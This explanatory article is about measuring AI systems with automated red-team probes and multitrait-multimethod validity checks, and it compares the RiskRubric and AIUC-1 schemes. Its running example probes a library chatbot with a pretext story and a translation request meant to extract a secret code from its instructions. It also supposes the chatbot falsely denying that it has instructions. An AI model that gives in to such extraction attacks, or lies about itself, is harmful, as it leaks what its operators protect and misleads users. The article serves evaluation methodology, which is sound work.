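# Can one set of automated red-team probes measure reliability, transparency, safety and impact separately?

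## What automated probes do and what is claimed from their scores

In automated red-teaming, a program sends an AI system a large number of prompts written to make it fail, a second program grades the answers, and the tester reports the results as scores. The name comes from security work, where a company hires a "red team" to attack its own defenses. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that pays people to try to break into its vault. Their findings depend on what the bank gives them, since they would learn about the doors from using lockpicks and about the staff from reading personnel files.

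A probe is a prompt or scripted exchange meant to provoke one particular kind of failure, and a probe set is a collection of probes that a tester runs and scores together. The usual targets are large language models, which answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language, and agents, which use such a model to take actions like sending email or making purchases. Testers often report several scores, one for each property they care about. Suppose a tester reports scores for reliability, transparency, safety and impact, which is a test case and not anyone's official list. The scores alone don't show whether these are four separate findings about the system or one finding reported under four names, though a buyer will naturally read them as four.

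### From a prompt to a grade

Suppose a public library puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot's instructions contain the code for the staff-room door, 4417, and a rule against giving it to visitors. The probe is a message from a visitor asking for the code.

The testing software usually sends variations of the plain request as well, each using a different attack technique. In one, the visitor claims to be the new caretaker, locked out in the rain. In another, the visitor asks for a French translation of the chatbot's instructions. Most of the tools that CSET examined run prompts and steps fixed in advance. Many others, such as the Python tool PyRIT, use another AI system to attack the target.

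The chatbot answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The judge can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model. A rule that searches for "4417" will miss an answer that spells out the digits. A language model will probably catch that answer, but if it hasn't been given the real code, it may also count a made-up code as a failure. So two judges can disagree about the same answer. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, of which 18 could run tests directly against a target. More than half of those 18 used AI judges, and none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring. The documentation did not discuss how dependable the AI judges' scores were.

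If the tester has 50 probes of this kind and sends each in four variations, there are 200 attempts. If the judge rules that the chatbot failed in 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15%. Vendors publish such figures. On Enkrypt AI's leaderboard, a jailbreak score of 18% means that 18% of the attempts to get the model past its safety rules succeeded. The percentage depends on the probes and the judge as well as on the model, so weaker attacks would have produced a lower one.

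The tester then subtracts the failure percentage from 100 and calls the result the safety score, so a 15% failure rate becomes a score of 85. A weighted average of the property scores gives an overall score, and a cutoff table converts that into a letter grade. If safety has a weight of 16%, a drop in the safety score from 85 to 60 lowers the overall score by four points, which may not change the letter grade.

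The tester chose the label "safety". Giving away a door code is unsafe, but it is also a failure to follow an instruction, and another tester might count it as a reliability failure. If the chatbot denied having any instructions, that would be relevant to transparency. For impact, the judge could estimate how much damage a stranger with the code might do. A tester could run the 200 attempts once, have the judge read every transcript four times, with a different question each time, and publish four scores.

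### Two schemes in current use

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry nonprofit, launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to grade AI models from A to F on six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. At launch it covered more than 40 models. According to *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), the evidence for each model comes from more than 1,000 reliability prompts, more than 200 adversarial prompts, an analysis of risk indicators and a review of the model card (the developer's published description of the model). Sima calls the pillars "independent", which presumably means that CSA grades each one separately. The announcement has no data to support the much stronger claim that the grades also vary independently from model to model.

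AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It covers six domains (data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society) and leads to a certificate rather than a set of grades. The July 2026 text requires outside testing only for security, safety and reliability. AIUC attached that text to its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the international Financial Stability Board. The table shows what each scheme relies on for each property.

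| Property | RiskRubric at launch | AIUC-1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Probes: attempts to override the model's instructions, jailbreaks, hostile code | Outside adversarial tests, plus safeguards |
| Safety | Adversarial prompts aimed at harmful content | Outside tests for harmful output, out-of-scope output and risks the customer defines |
| Reliability | Repeated prompts; the score reflects how much the answers vary | Outside tests for made-up facts and for misuse of tools |
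| Privacy | Probes for leaked training data and for requests for personal data | Mainly policies and safeguards |
| Transparency | Published data sources, training disclosures, license terms | An optional policy with model cards and similar papers, under accountability |
| Reputation | The model's history over time | No counterpart |
| Society | No counterpart | The model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

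Both schemes assess transparency from documents. Neither has a score called impact. The closest is AIUC-1's society domain, where the main evidence is a report of tests run by someone else. Privacy under AIUC-1 is assessed from both documents and tests, since *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists data leakage among the things AIUC's technical tests try to provoke. Sigman works for Schellman, a firm that audits against the standard.

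The two schemes also put the same behavior in different categories. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) places false or misleading answers under safety, where CSA checks the model's output against trusted references. AIUC-1 places made-up facts under reliability. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would therefore do well on RiskRubric's reliability pillar, which rewards consistency, and badly on AIUC-1's reliability tests. AIUC-1 also splits unauthorized actions by agents between two categories, with one requirement under security and another, covering tool use, under reliability.

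CSA has since revised its scheme. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) described the second version in June, with a platform launch planned for the third quarter. A pillar called "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its scope, replaces reputation. Security now carries 20% of the total and the other five pillars 16% each. CSA dropped reputation because it concluded that the pillar had mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behavior. A check on separate scores should find this kind of fault, though CSA seems to have found it by thinking about what the pillar contained and not by analyzing the scores.

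In *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal*, Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, reports more than 3,000 tests under AIUC-1 with no critical failures. The tests were drawn from a taxonomy of 86 risk categories and 73 attack categories, but the number of categories doesn't show how many different things the tests measured.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, while accredited auditors collect the evidence. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this to credit rating agencies taking payment from the companies they rate. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. Zeltser also warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. The July 2026 text supports this warning for society, but only partly for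 safety, because of the outside tests. AIUC concedes that a market relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", and the same can happen within one probe set.

### Telling one measurement from four

Someone has twenty buckets of water, some hot and some cold, some full and some nearly empty. They take each bucket's temperature with two thermometers of different makes and weigh it on two different scales.

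Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two instruments' readings rise and fall together across the buckets. To compute it, we express each reading as its distance above or below that instrument's average, in units of the instrument's standard deviation (its typical spread). We then multiply each bucket's two figures together and average the products over all the buckets. A result of 1 means the paired readings fall on a perfect rising line. A result near 0 means they have little or no straight-line relationship, though they may be related in some other way.

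In AI testing, the buckets are the AI systems, and the systems whose scores the evaluator correlates are the panel. The evaluator needs several systems with different scores to calculate a correlation. Four scores for a single chatbot are therefore not enough, however many prompts went into them, and neither is a list of agents that all passed with zero critical failures.

Correlation compares each reading only with its own instrument's average, so it ignores the general level of the scores. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer will show very different averages for the same twenty buckets and still correlate perfectly. This matters because differences in average score are a common kind of evidence. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from a single Aymara AI pipeline that turns written safety policies into adversarial prompts and has an AI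 judge score the answers. Average scores across ten safety domains ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, and a statistical test confirmed that scores differed between domains and between models. These results usefully show that the models did far worse on some sets of prompts than on others, but they do not show that the ten domains are ten properties. Testing that would require checking whether the models that beat their rivals on misinformation also beat them on privacy.

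When the two thermometers agree across the buckets, that is convergent evidence, because different methods meant to measure the same property give matching results. Discriminant evidence is a divergence between the thermometer and scale readings, provided that the gap is more than noise. This condition matters because a broken scale that shows random numbers won't correlate with a thermometer either, and that doesn't prove it measures weight.

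This is why evaluators also need score consistency, which is how closely a score repeats when they repeat the measurement. They need validity too, which is the support that evidence and argument give for reading a score as a measure of the property on its label. A bathroom scale labeled "thermometer" can give the same reading every time, but that reading isn't a valid measure of temperature.

Psychologists call the consistency of scores "reliability", so "the safety score is reliable" may mean that the score repeats well or that it tracks how dependable the AI system is. From here on, reliability means only the property of the AI system. The two are related in practice, because RiskRubric's reliability pillar measures how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and a model with erratic answers will presumably also get a less repeatable safety score. The variation that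 CSA wants to measure in the reliability pillar would then be a source of error in the safety pillar.

If the four instruments were replaced by one device with two dials, marked "temperature" and "weight" but driven by the same spring, the dials would move together whatever was in the buckets. Method variance is the variation in readings that comes from the instrument instead of the thing measured. In a probe set, the method is everything that affects a score other than the property itself, including the source of the prompts, the attack technique, the answer format and the judge. A judge that is equally lenient with every system does little harm here, because it raises all the scores alike. A judge that overrates long, polite refusals does more harm, because it favors the systems that write that way, and if it grades all four properties, it raises those systems' scores on all of them.

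However, a strong correlation does not prove that the gadget is faulty. If whoever filled the buckets ran the hot tap longer than the cold one, the hot buckets will be heavier, and a working thermometer and a working scale will give closely correlated readings even though they measure different things. The same may be true of AI systems, because a developer that works hard on one property may well work hard on the others.

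Correlations between grades in RiskRubric's launch version are hard to interpret because property and method change together. If transparency and safety grades were nearly unrelated across models, the reason could be that they measure different properties, or only that transparency is graded from documentation and safety from probes. A close correlation between security and safety grades could mean that the properties overlap, or it could arise because both grades rely on adversarial prompts and the same testing engine. Psychologists address this problem by measuring every property with several methods and comparing all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

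CSA's second version moves some way in that direction. Several organizations will run their own testing engines, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, and each engine must produce stable scores when it retests the same target. With several engines per pillar, CSA could check whether they agree. But the new confidence index, as Catteddu describes it, depends on how many engines contributed to a score, not on whether they agree. It is also unclear how much the engines will differ. They all implement CSA's set of indicators, and according to SecurityBrief US, Tumeryk's chief executive co-authored the concept paper for the new version.

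## Defining the four properties and what a probe can observe of each

A correlation between safety scores and reliability scores means little until the evaluator has defined what counts as a failure of each. Test builders often leave such definitions vague. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences. About 22% of the articles did not define what the benchmark measured. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, and the reviewers cite "harmlessness" as an example. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggests. These figures are rough, since two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately.

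Reliability, transparency, safety and impact have no agreed definitions. The definitions below are working ones, and an evaluator could reasonably choose others, as long as they choose before seeing the scores. Afterwards, it is too tempting to adjust a definition until the correlations match what they expected.

### Reliability

Reliability is how dependably a system does its assigned job correctly, over repeated use and under the conditions in which people will actually use it. This is close to the international definition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes: a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Giving the right opening hours to fifty visitors who each word the question differently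 is evidence that the library's chatbot is reliable, while making up different hours the next day is evidence that it isn't.

A single hostile probe is poor evidence here. A public chatbot will be attacked at times, but most visitors ask ordinary questions, such as when the library closes.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability without attacks. They ran 15 models as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA, which has general assistant tasks such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent did every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data the agents' tools returned, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and had the agents rate their own confidence. From the results they computed twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability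 (whether an agent's confidence matches its success) and safety.

Whether outcome consistency, one of the twelve metrics, measures reliability depends on the definition of reliability. For each task we take the share p of runs that succeeded, calculate (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 on it, an agent that succeeds in three scores 0.04, and an agent that fails all five also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues wanted metrics that don't depend on accuracy, which is useful in practice because if an agent always fails at the same tasks, its owner can fix those tasks or keep the agent away from them. But a chatbot that always gives the wrong opening hours isn't reliable under the definition above, so an evaluator who uses this metric needs to report accuracy next to it.

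Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as part of reliability, but they leave it out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide rare disasters. In a scheme that scores reliability and safety separately, their two safety metrics belong only under safety, because otherwise the two properties would overlap by definition.

### Transparency

Transparency is the extent to which people can accurately find out what a system is, how its developer made it and what its answers are based on. Part of it depends on what the developer has disclosed, which no prompt can reveal. To learn whether a company has disclosed its training data sources and test results, an evaluator has to look at what the company has published, as CSA does for RiskRubric. A chatbot may answer a question about its training data, but it could be making the answer up, and checking would require records that the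 company may not have published.

The other part of transparency is behavior, which probes can observe. Suppose the library's chatbot has instructions it isn't allowed to share, and a visitor asks whether it has any. "Yes, but I can't tell you what they are" is an accurate self-description and counts in favor of transparency, while "No" is false and counts against it. The evaluator can grade the answer because the library knows whether the instructions exist.

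NIST is working on a related behavior, whether an agent's sources support its claims. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes NIST's test system, which writes research reports and then checks every citation against the source document. It checks whether the source supports the claim, whether the report leaves out part of the source's message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. NIST calls the checkers "evaluation probes", but they function as judges, since they grade text and don't provoke failures.

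How much a developer publishes doesn't determine whether its chatbot cites sources carefully or invents citations, so a single transparency score covering both would hide the difference between them.

### Safety

Safety is how well a system avoids outputs and actions that break a stated rule against harm, both under attack and in ordinary use. Keeping the door code secret in every variation of the probe is evidence of safety. Red-team probes suit this property best because the evidence is in the transcript. But a chatbot that refused every request would also keep the code secret, so a safety test needs some harmless requests alongside the hostile ones to reveal constant refusal as a reliability failure.

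Most safety tests record less than the transcript contains. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. If the library's instructions forbid the chatbot from revealing either the staff-room code or the brand of biscuits in the staff room, a pass/fail count scores both leaks the same.

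Weighting violations by severity helps, but the safety score then depends on the weights chosen. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity of the violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of its tasks gets the same score, and would rank higher on pass rate, by 97.5% to 90%. Which agent is safer depends on whether one high-severity violation is as bad as four low-severity ones, which probing cannot determine.

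Yu and colleagues describe safety measurement as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". An evaluator picks prompts to represent an abstract idea, treats the system's answers as a sample of its behavior in use, relies on a judge's verdicts to identify harm in those answers, and summarizes the verdicts as a percentage. Each step can lose information. For instance, the prompts in 68% of the benchmarks are single exchanges, while real visitors can ask follow-up questions. Halving the percentage therefore doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

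Their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, show how the last step can mislead. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate and toxicity. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, requests involving hate were nearly three times as common as those involving self-harm. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of the requests gives about 1 failure per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 for hate, so the gap grows from roughly twofold to sixfold. This calculation assumes that the model fails on real requests as often as on test prompts, which may be wrong, but leaving out frequency amounts to assuming that all types of request are equally common.

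### Impact

Impact is the difference a system makes to people once they use it, for better or worse. A red-team transcript does not show evidence of good impact, such as visitors with the chatbot finding their books faster than visitors without it, or of bad impact, such as a stranger using a leaked code to get into the staff room and steal a handbag.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the accuracy or toxicity of an output a first-order effect, and the longer-term results of people using the system second-order effects. According to the paper, benchmarks measure only first-order effects.

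NIST planned its ARIA program (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), launched in 2024, with this gap in mind. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model testing compares a system's outputs with known answers. In red-teaming, testers look for harmful outputs and ways to provoke them. In field testing, people, perhaps several thousand of them, use the system in realistic settings over several sessions, under test or control conditions. For the library, model testing would check the chatbot's answers about opening hours, and red-teamers would try to get it to reveal the door code. In a field test, some visitors would use the chatbot and others the front desk, and the evaluator would record which of them came on a day the library was closed. NIST states that red-teaming can't directly show whether the flaws it finds occur in regular use.

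A probe result can still be one input to an estimate of impact. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly legal cost of one model's copyright failures on a medium-sized platform by multiplying five numbers, of which only the first comes from probes: the model's failure rate on a benchmark (0.6%), the share of requests that try to provoke such failures (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2%), the number of requests per year (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600). The result is on the order of $10,000 a year.

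The number of users can affect impact more than the failure rate does. In scenarios about teenagers who had injured themselves in a suicide attempt, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%. But they estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the relevant users and Claude 3%. Nobody observed this harm, and the usage figures are guesses. Still, a judge who estimates impact from a transcript leaves out the number of users, and would rate the two models about the same.

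### One leaked door code under four headings

Suppose the message from the locked-out caretaker works and the chatbot replies "4417". This is a clear safety failure, at least against that attack. It is little evidence of how reliable the chatbot is until the evaluator has sent the message several more times and seen how the chatbot handles ordinary questions. The reply is hardly evidence about transparency, and if anything it counts in the chatbot's favor, since the chatbot has accurately described part of its instructions. The impact depends on whether the code still works and whether anyone uses it.

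If the judge enters the leak as a failure under all four headings anyway, the scores will correlate because of the bookkeeping. Let L be the number of leaks for each system in the panel, S the number of its other safety failures and R the number of its other reliability failures. The safety total is then L + S and the reliability total is L + R. Suppose that L, S and R are unrelated across the panel and have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation). The correlation between the two totals is the variance they share divided by the variance of each total:

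Var(L) / (Var(L) + Var(S)) = 1/2

So the correlation is 0.5, even though the other safety failures and the other reliability failures are uncorrelated. If the leaks have four times the variance of the other failures, the correlation rises to 0.8. If the judge grades the same transcripts under each heading and always gives the same verdict, the correlation is 1.

Scoring the same response on two properties can also lower the correlation between them. If the chatbot denies having any instructions, it passes on safety because it kept the code secret, but fails on transparency because it made a false statement about itself. With enough probes like that, safety and transparency will appear negatively correlated.

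To avoid both effects, the evaluator can assign each probe to only one property before testing. This removes the overlap created by the scoring, but a real overlap may remain. A chatbot that is bad at following instructions will probably do badly on both the safety and reliability probes, and the evaluator would want to know that.

### Properties that cause their indicators, and indexes

Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed treat what they measure as a composite of several parts. They recommend measuring the parts separately. Whether the parts should correlate depends on how they relate to the whole.

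Some properties cause the signs by which we recognize them. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, give the example of melancholia, which makes people tired and disturbs their sleep. In their notation, each observed sign, or indicator, is

y = λη + ε

where η is the hidden property, λ is how strongly the indicator depends on it, and ε is error. If we express everything in standard-deviation units and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their λs. With a λ of 0.8 for both tiredness and bad sleep, it would be 0.64. If the correlation turned out to be near zero, at least one of them would have to be a poor sign of melancholia.

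Socio-economic status works the other way round. Researchers construct it from indicators such as income, education and occupation:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

Here the x's are the indicators, the γ's are their weights, and ζ covers whatever the list leaves out. A pay raise increases a person's status but doesn't give them a degree. The indicators of such an index may correlate positively, negatively or not at all, and none of these results would show that the index is bad. *Being Inconsistent About Consistency* makes the same distinction for coefficient alpha, a common statistic for how closely the items of a questionnaire correlate with each other. A low alpha is a bad sign in an anxiety questionnaire, but not in every instrument.

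The Apgar score, which health professionals use to check newborn babies, is also an index. A baby gets 0, 1 or 2 points each for skin color, pulse, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing. These signs often go together, since a baby without enough oxygen will lose color. But according to *The Apgar score and race*, Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the score, thought color reflected breathing and heart rate after a delay. Poor color with strong breathing and a strong pulse means that the baby is recovering. Dropping color from the score because it correlates poorly with the other signs would lose that information.

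Correlations alone can't show which kind of property an evaluator is dealing with. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that method variance can make indicators correlate too. The evaluator has to decide from the definition, which suggests a common cause if an improvement in the property would raise all the indicators at once, and an index if dropping one indicator would change what the property means.

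Some methodologists would rather not use this kind of index. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, argues that the ideas behind it are hard to defend. He compares a single score for several different things to a single answer to a survey question that asks about two things. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* defends indexes, provided researchers choose an outcome for the index to predict and let that outcome determine the weights. A library might weight the parts of a reliability index by how well they predict complaints from visitors. A bank would probably get different weights, and its "reliability" would then be a different quantity from the library's. That seems acceptable if both publish the outcome they chose, but their scores could not be compared.

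Reliability looks like an index that combines several separate properties. In the Princeton study, calibration (the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate) generally improved with model size while consistency often got worse, which would be odd if one hidden property drove both. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness with equal weights, but accept that other weights may suit other uses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Including these changes what the total means.

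Transparency is an index too. A conscientious developer may publish a lot and also train a model to describe itself accurately, but neither causes the other. Impact is also made up of parts, but Yu and colleagues multiply them in their copyright estimate, so a failure rate of zero makes the estimate zero.

Safety is hard to classify. If training gives a model a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, that tendency should affect its answers about weapons, hate speech and self-harm alike, and the scores should correlate. If developers patch each kind of harm separately, safety is an index of separate protections. Yu and colleagues hold that safety is not a single concept, but the common-cause model is a useful starting hypothesis because the correlations could contradict it.

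An index still needs convergent evidence for each part, meaning that separate measurements of the same part should agree, but different parts don't have to agree with each other. For example, two nurses who take the same baby's pulse should get the same number, even if the baby's color suggests a different state of health. The table applies this requirement to the four properties.

| Property | Model | Scores that should agree | Scores that need not agree |
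|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Index | Consistency on two different sets of ordinary tasks | Consistency and calibration |
| Transparency | Index | Accuracy of self-description under two sets of questions | Self-description and published documents |
| Safety | Common cause, as a hypothesis | Refusal of different kinds of harmful request, under different attacks | None, if the hypothesis is right |
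| Impact | Index | Two field studies of the same outcome among similar users | Failure rate and number of users |

If two reliability scores disagree, the evaluator should therefore check what went into them before concluding that one is wrong, because a consistency score and a calibration score can differ when both are correct. It is more worrying when the same metric behaves differently on different tasks. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues measured how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and found that newer models had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. A single averaged reliability score would have hidden this difference, so the multitrait-multimethod matrix should have a separate entry for each part of an index.

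## Designing a test that crosses properties with methods

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike complained that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought this was far too high for such different traits and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater who likes someone marks them up on everything. He was probably right, but he had only common sense to judge what the correlation should have been. Common sense is even less help in judging a correlation of 0.63 between safety and reliability scores, because nobody knows how closely those two properties are related.

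Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, retell the story and propose a design that uses data instead of common sense. They start from the premise that nobody can measure a trait on its own, because every test is a "trait-method unit" whose scores reflect both the trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two influences, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. Fiske (1997), in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, credits the idea to Campbell.

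### Twelve scores and 66 correlations

Suppose an evaluator has a panel of library chatbots and three ways of testing them. The methods in this table are invented, but an evaluator could carry them out.

| Property | A rule checks answers to scripted prompts | A language model grades long chats with another AI | Librarians grade sessions with recruited visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Right opening hours under fifty wordings | Right answers throughout a rambling chat | Right answers to whatever visitors ask |
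| Transparency | Correct yes or no on whether it has hidden instructions | Accurate account of itself under questioning | Accurate replies when visitors ask what it is |
| Safety | No door code in the answer | No harmful disclosure in twenty turns | No harmful disclosure to visitors who try for one |
| Impact | Errands completed in a simulated library | Judge's estimate of the trouble caused | Books found and trips wasted |

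Reliability and transparency are indexes, and each row covers only one part of its property. The reliability row covers accuracy on ordinary questions, and the transparency row covers self-description. Impact fits the design badly because only the sessions with visitors measure it as defined earlier. The other two entries are proxies, and if the three impact scores disagree, the first explanation to check is that the proxies may not measure impact well.

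Measuring four properties with three methods gives each chatbot 12 scores. Pairing each score with the 11 others gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 correlations across the panel, which fall into three kinds.

| What the two scores share | Psychologists' name | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Property only | Monotrait-heteromethod | 4 properties × 3 pairs of methods = 12 |
| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod | 6 pairs of properties × 3 methods = 18 |
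| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | 12 mixed pairs × 3 pairs of methods = 36 |

The correlation between rule-checked safety and librarian-graded safety is one of the 12. Rule-checked safety's correlation with rule-checked reliability is one of the 18, and its correlation with librarian-graded reliability is one of the 36. The evaluator enters each score's consistency on the diagonal of the table, where the score would otherwise be correlated with itself.

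### The rules for reading the matrix

Campbell and Fiske give four rules.

1. Scores for the same property from different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of these same-property correlations should be higher than the correlations of either score with scores that share neither its property nor its method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations of either score with other properties that the same method measures.
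4. The properties should correlate in the same pattern whatever the method. If safety goes with reliability more than with transparency when a rule does the grading, it should do so when librarians do the grading.

Results that meet the first rule are convergent evidence, and results that meet the others are discriminant evidence. In the library matrix, the second and third rules each compare every same-property correlation with six others, which makes 144 comparisons.

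Later guides often list five rules but disagree on the fifth. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, adds that the consistency figures should be the highest in the table. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add that the average correlation between traits should be about equal under every method.

A small real matrix shows why one needs more than the first rule. In data that a researcher named Mayo published in 1956, 166 people had ratings from their peers for intelligence and effort, plus an objective measure of each. Campbell and Fiske arrange the results like this, with score consistency in brackets where Mayo had it:

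| | Intelligence, peers | Effort, peers | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, peers | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, peers | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | 0.46 | 0.29 | – | |
| Effort, objective | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |

The same-trait correlations are 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort, but the peers' ratings of intelligence correlate just as well with the objective measure of effort as with the objective measure of intelligence. An article that reported only the same-trait correlations would leave out this problem and still persuade most readers. The peers' two ratings also correlate with each other at 0.66, compared with 0.10 for the two objective measures, so much of the 0.66 is probably a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone influences both ratings.

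Other matrices look worse. In one, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test for the same trait. Campbell and Fiske reviewed about a dozen data sets, not chosen for poor results, and found that method variance usually exceeded trait variance.

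### An invented example with known answers

With real data nobody knows the true amounts of property and method variance. With invented data we can choose them and see what the matrix does. Suppose that every score in the library matrix is a sum of three parts:

score = property part + method part + error

The method part is what a method adds to a chatbot's scores on all four properties. We set the variance of each score at 1, with 0.40 from the property, 0.35 from the method and 0.25 from error. The true correlation between any two properties is 0.30. The effects of the three methods are independent of each other and of the properties, and the errors are independent of each other and of everything else.

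Because each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores is simply the variance they have in common.

- Same property, different methods: they share the property part, so the correlation is 0.40.
- Different properties, same method: they share the whole method part and 30% of the property part, so the correlation is 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.47.
- Nothing in common: only the link between the properties remains, so the correlation is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.

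If the evaluator repeats a measurement with the same method, every component of the score except the error stays the same, so score consistency is 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75.

The 0.40 is well above zero and also above 0.12, so these scores carry information about their properties. But it is below 0.47, so the matrix fails the third rule. Even though the property is the largest single part of every score, a chatbot's rule-checked safety score predicts its rule-checked reliability score better than it predicts the safety score that librarians would give it.

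### Why one method cannot check itself

Most testers have one probe set and one judge. In the invented example, such a tester would see a correlation of 0.47 between safety and reliability and a consistency of 0.75 for each, and nothing else. Write v for the property variance, m for the method variance and r for the true correlation between the properties. The tester then knows that

v + m = 0.75

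rv + m = 0.47

Subtracting one line from the other gives v(1 − r) = 0.28. This equation has two unknowns, so the tester can pick a true correlation r and find a property variance v to match. Here are three possibilities.

| | As invented | No method variance | Unrelated properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property variance | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Method variance | 0.35 | 0 | 0.47 |
| True correlation between properties | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0 |
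| *Visible with one method:* | | | |
| Different properties, same method | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Score consistency | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *Visible only with a second method:* | | | |
| Same property, different methods | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Nothing in common | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0 |

The probes in the middle column are excellent, and the properties overlap. The properties in the last column are unrelated, and the whole correlation comes from the judge or the prompts. A tester with one method can't tell these two cases apart; as Campbell and Fiske write, there is "no way of distinguishing trait variance from unwanted method variance".

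Running more probes would make the score more precise, but the tester still wouldn't know what it meant. If the tester ran so many that the error disappeared, consistency would rise to 1 and the correlation to 0.63 in all three columns.

A second method settles the matter in this example because it supplies two new correlations. The same-property correlation equals v, and the correlation between scores with nothing in common equals rv. Dividing the second by the first removes v:

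r = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30

This is the true correlation we started with. Testers with a single method often use a different calculation, the standard correction for noise, which divides the correlation between two scores by the square root of the product of their consistencies:

0.47 / √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.63

The answer is about twice the true value. The correction removes random error but counts everything repeatable, including a judge's bias, as part of the property being measured.

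The ratio works when scores differ in quality, too, if we use all four cross-method correlations. For properties A and B and methods 1 and 2,

r = √[(A₁B₂ × B₁A₂) / (A₁A₂ × B₁B₂)]

where A₁B₂ is the correlation between A under method 1 and B under method 2, and so on. It still depends on the methods being independent. In Mayo's data it gives √[(0.46 × 0.29) / (0.46 × 0.40)] = 0.85 for intelligence and effort, which is hard to square with the 0.10 between the two objective measures. At least one assumption must be off, perhaps because the peers judged intelligence partly by how hard people worked.

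### When two methods are really one

The caretaker story and the request for a French translation hardly count as two methods, even if a tester runs both against every chatbot. The same author wrote both attacks, both test for the same code in a short written answer, and one judge grades them. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, ranging from score consistency, which is agreement between two measurements that are as similar as possible, to agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two templates with a common judge are near the consistency end.

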